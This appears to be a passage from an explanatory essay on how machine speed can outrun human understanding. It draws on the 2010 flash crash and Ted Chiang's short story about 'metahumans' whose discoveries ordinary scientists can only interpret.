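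Speed causes a different problem when people have to act before they can understand. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped cause a plunge in American share prices, which mostly recovered within about half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, and other researchers disputed parts of it. People can insist on understanding each step before a machine takes it, but they then lose much of the advantage of its speed. A company or country that does this may fall behind one that doesn't.

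Ted Chiang imagined where this could lead in a very short story that Nature published in 2000. The story is an editorial in a scientific journal, written 25 years after anyone last submitted original research. "Metahumans", people with greatly enhanced intelligence, now make all the discoveries. They share their findings directly from mind to mind, and ordinary scientists see only translations that are hard to understand.

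Some scientists in the story have given up. Others try to interpret metahuman science by puzzling over the translated papers, taking apart metahuman inventions and watching metahuman laboratories from a distance. In terms of the four abilities, these scientists can use the discoveries, check a few and follow some with great effort, but they no longer find new ones.

Metahumans don't explain their work to ordinary people, while today's AI systems answer questions for as long as people ask. Chiang's editorial still treats interpreting metahumans' work as worthwhile, because metahumans might overlook uses for their discoveries that matter only to ordinary people, such as a treatment that would let adults gradually become metahumans. It also points out that the people who invented the technology behind metahumans were no smarter than the editorial's readers.
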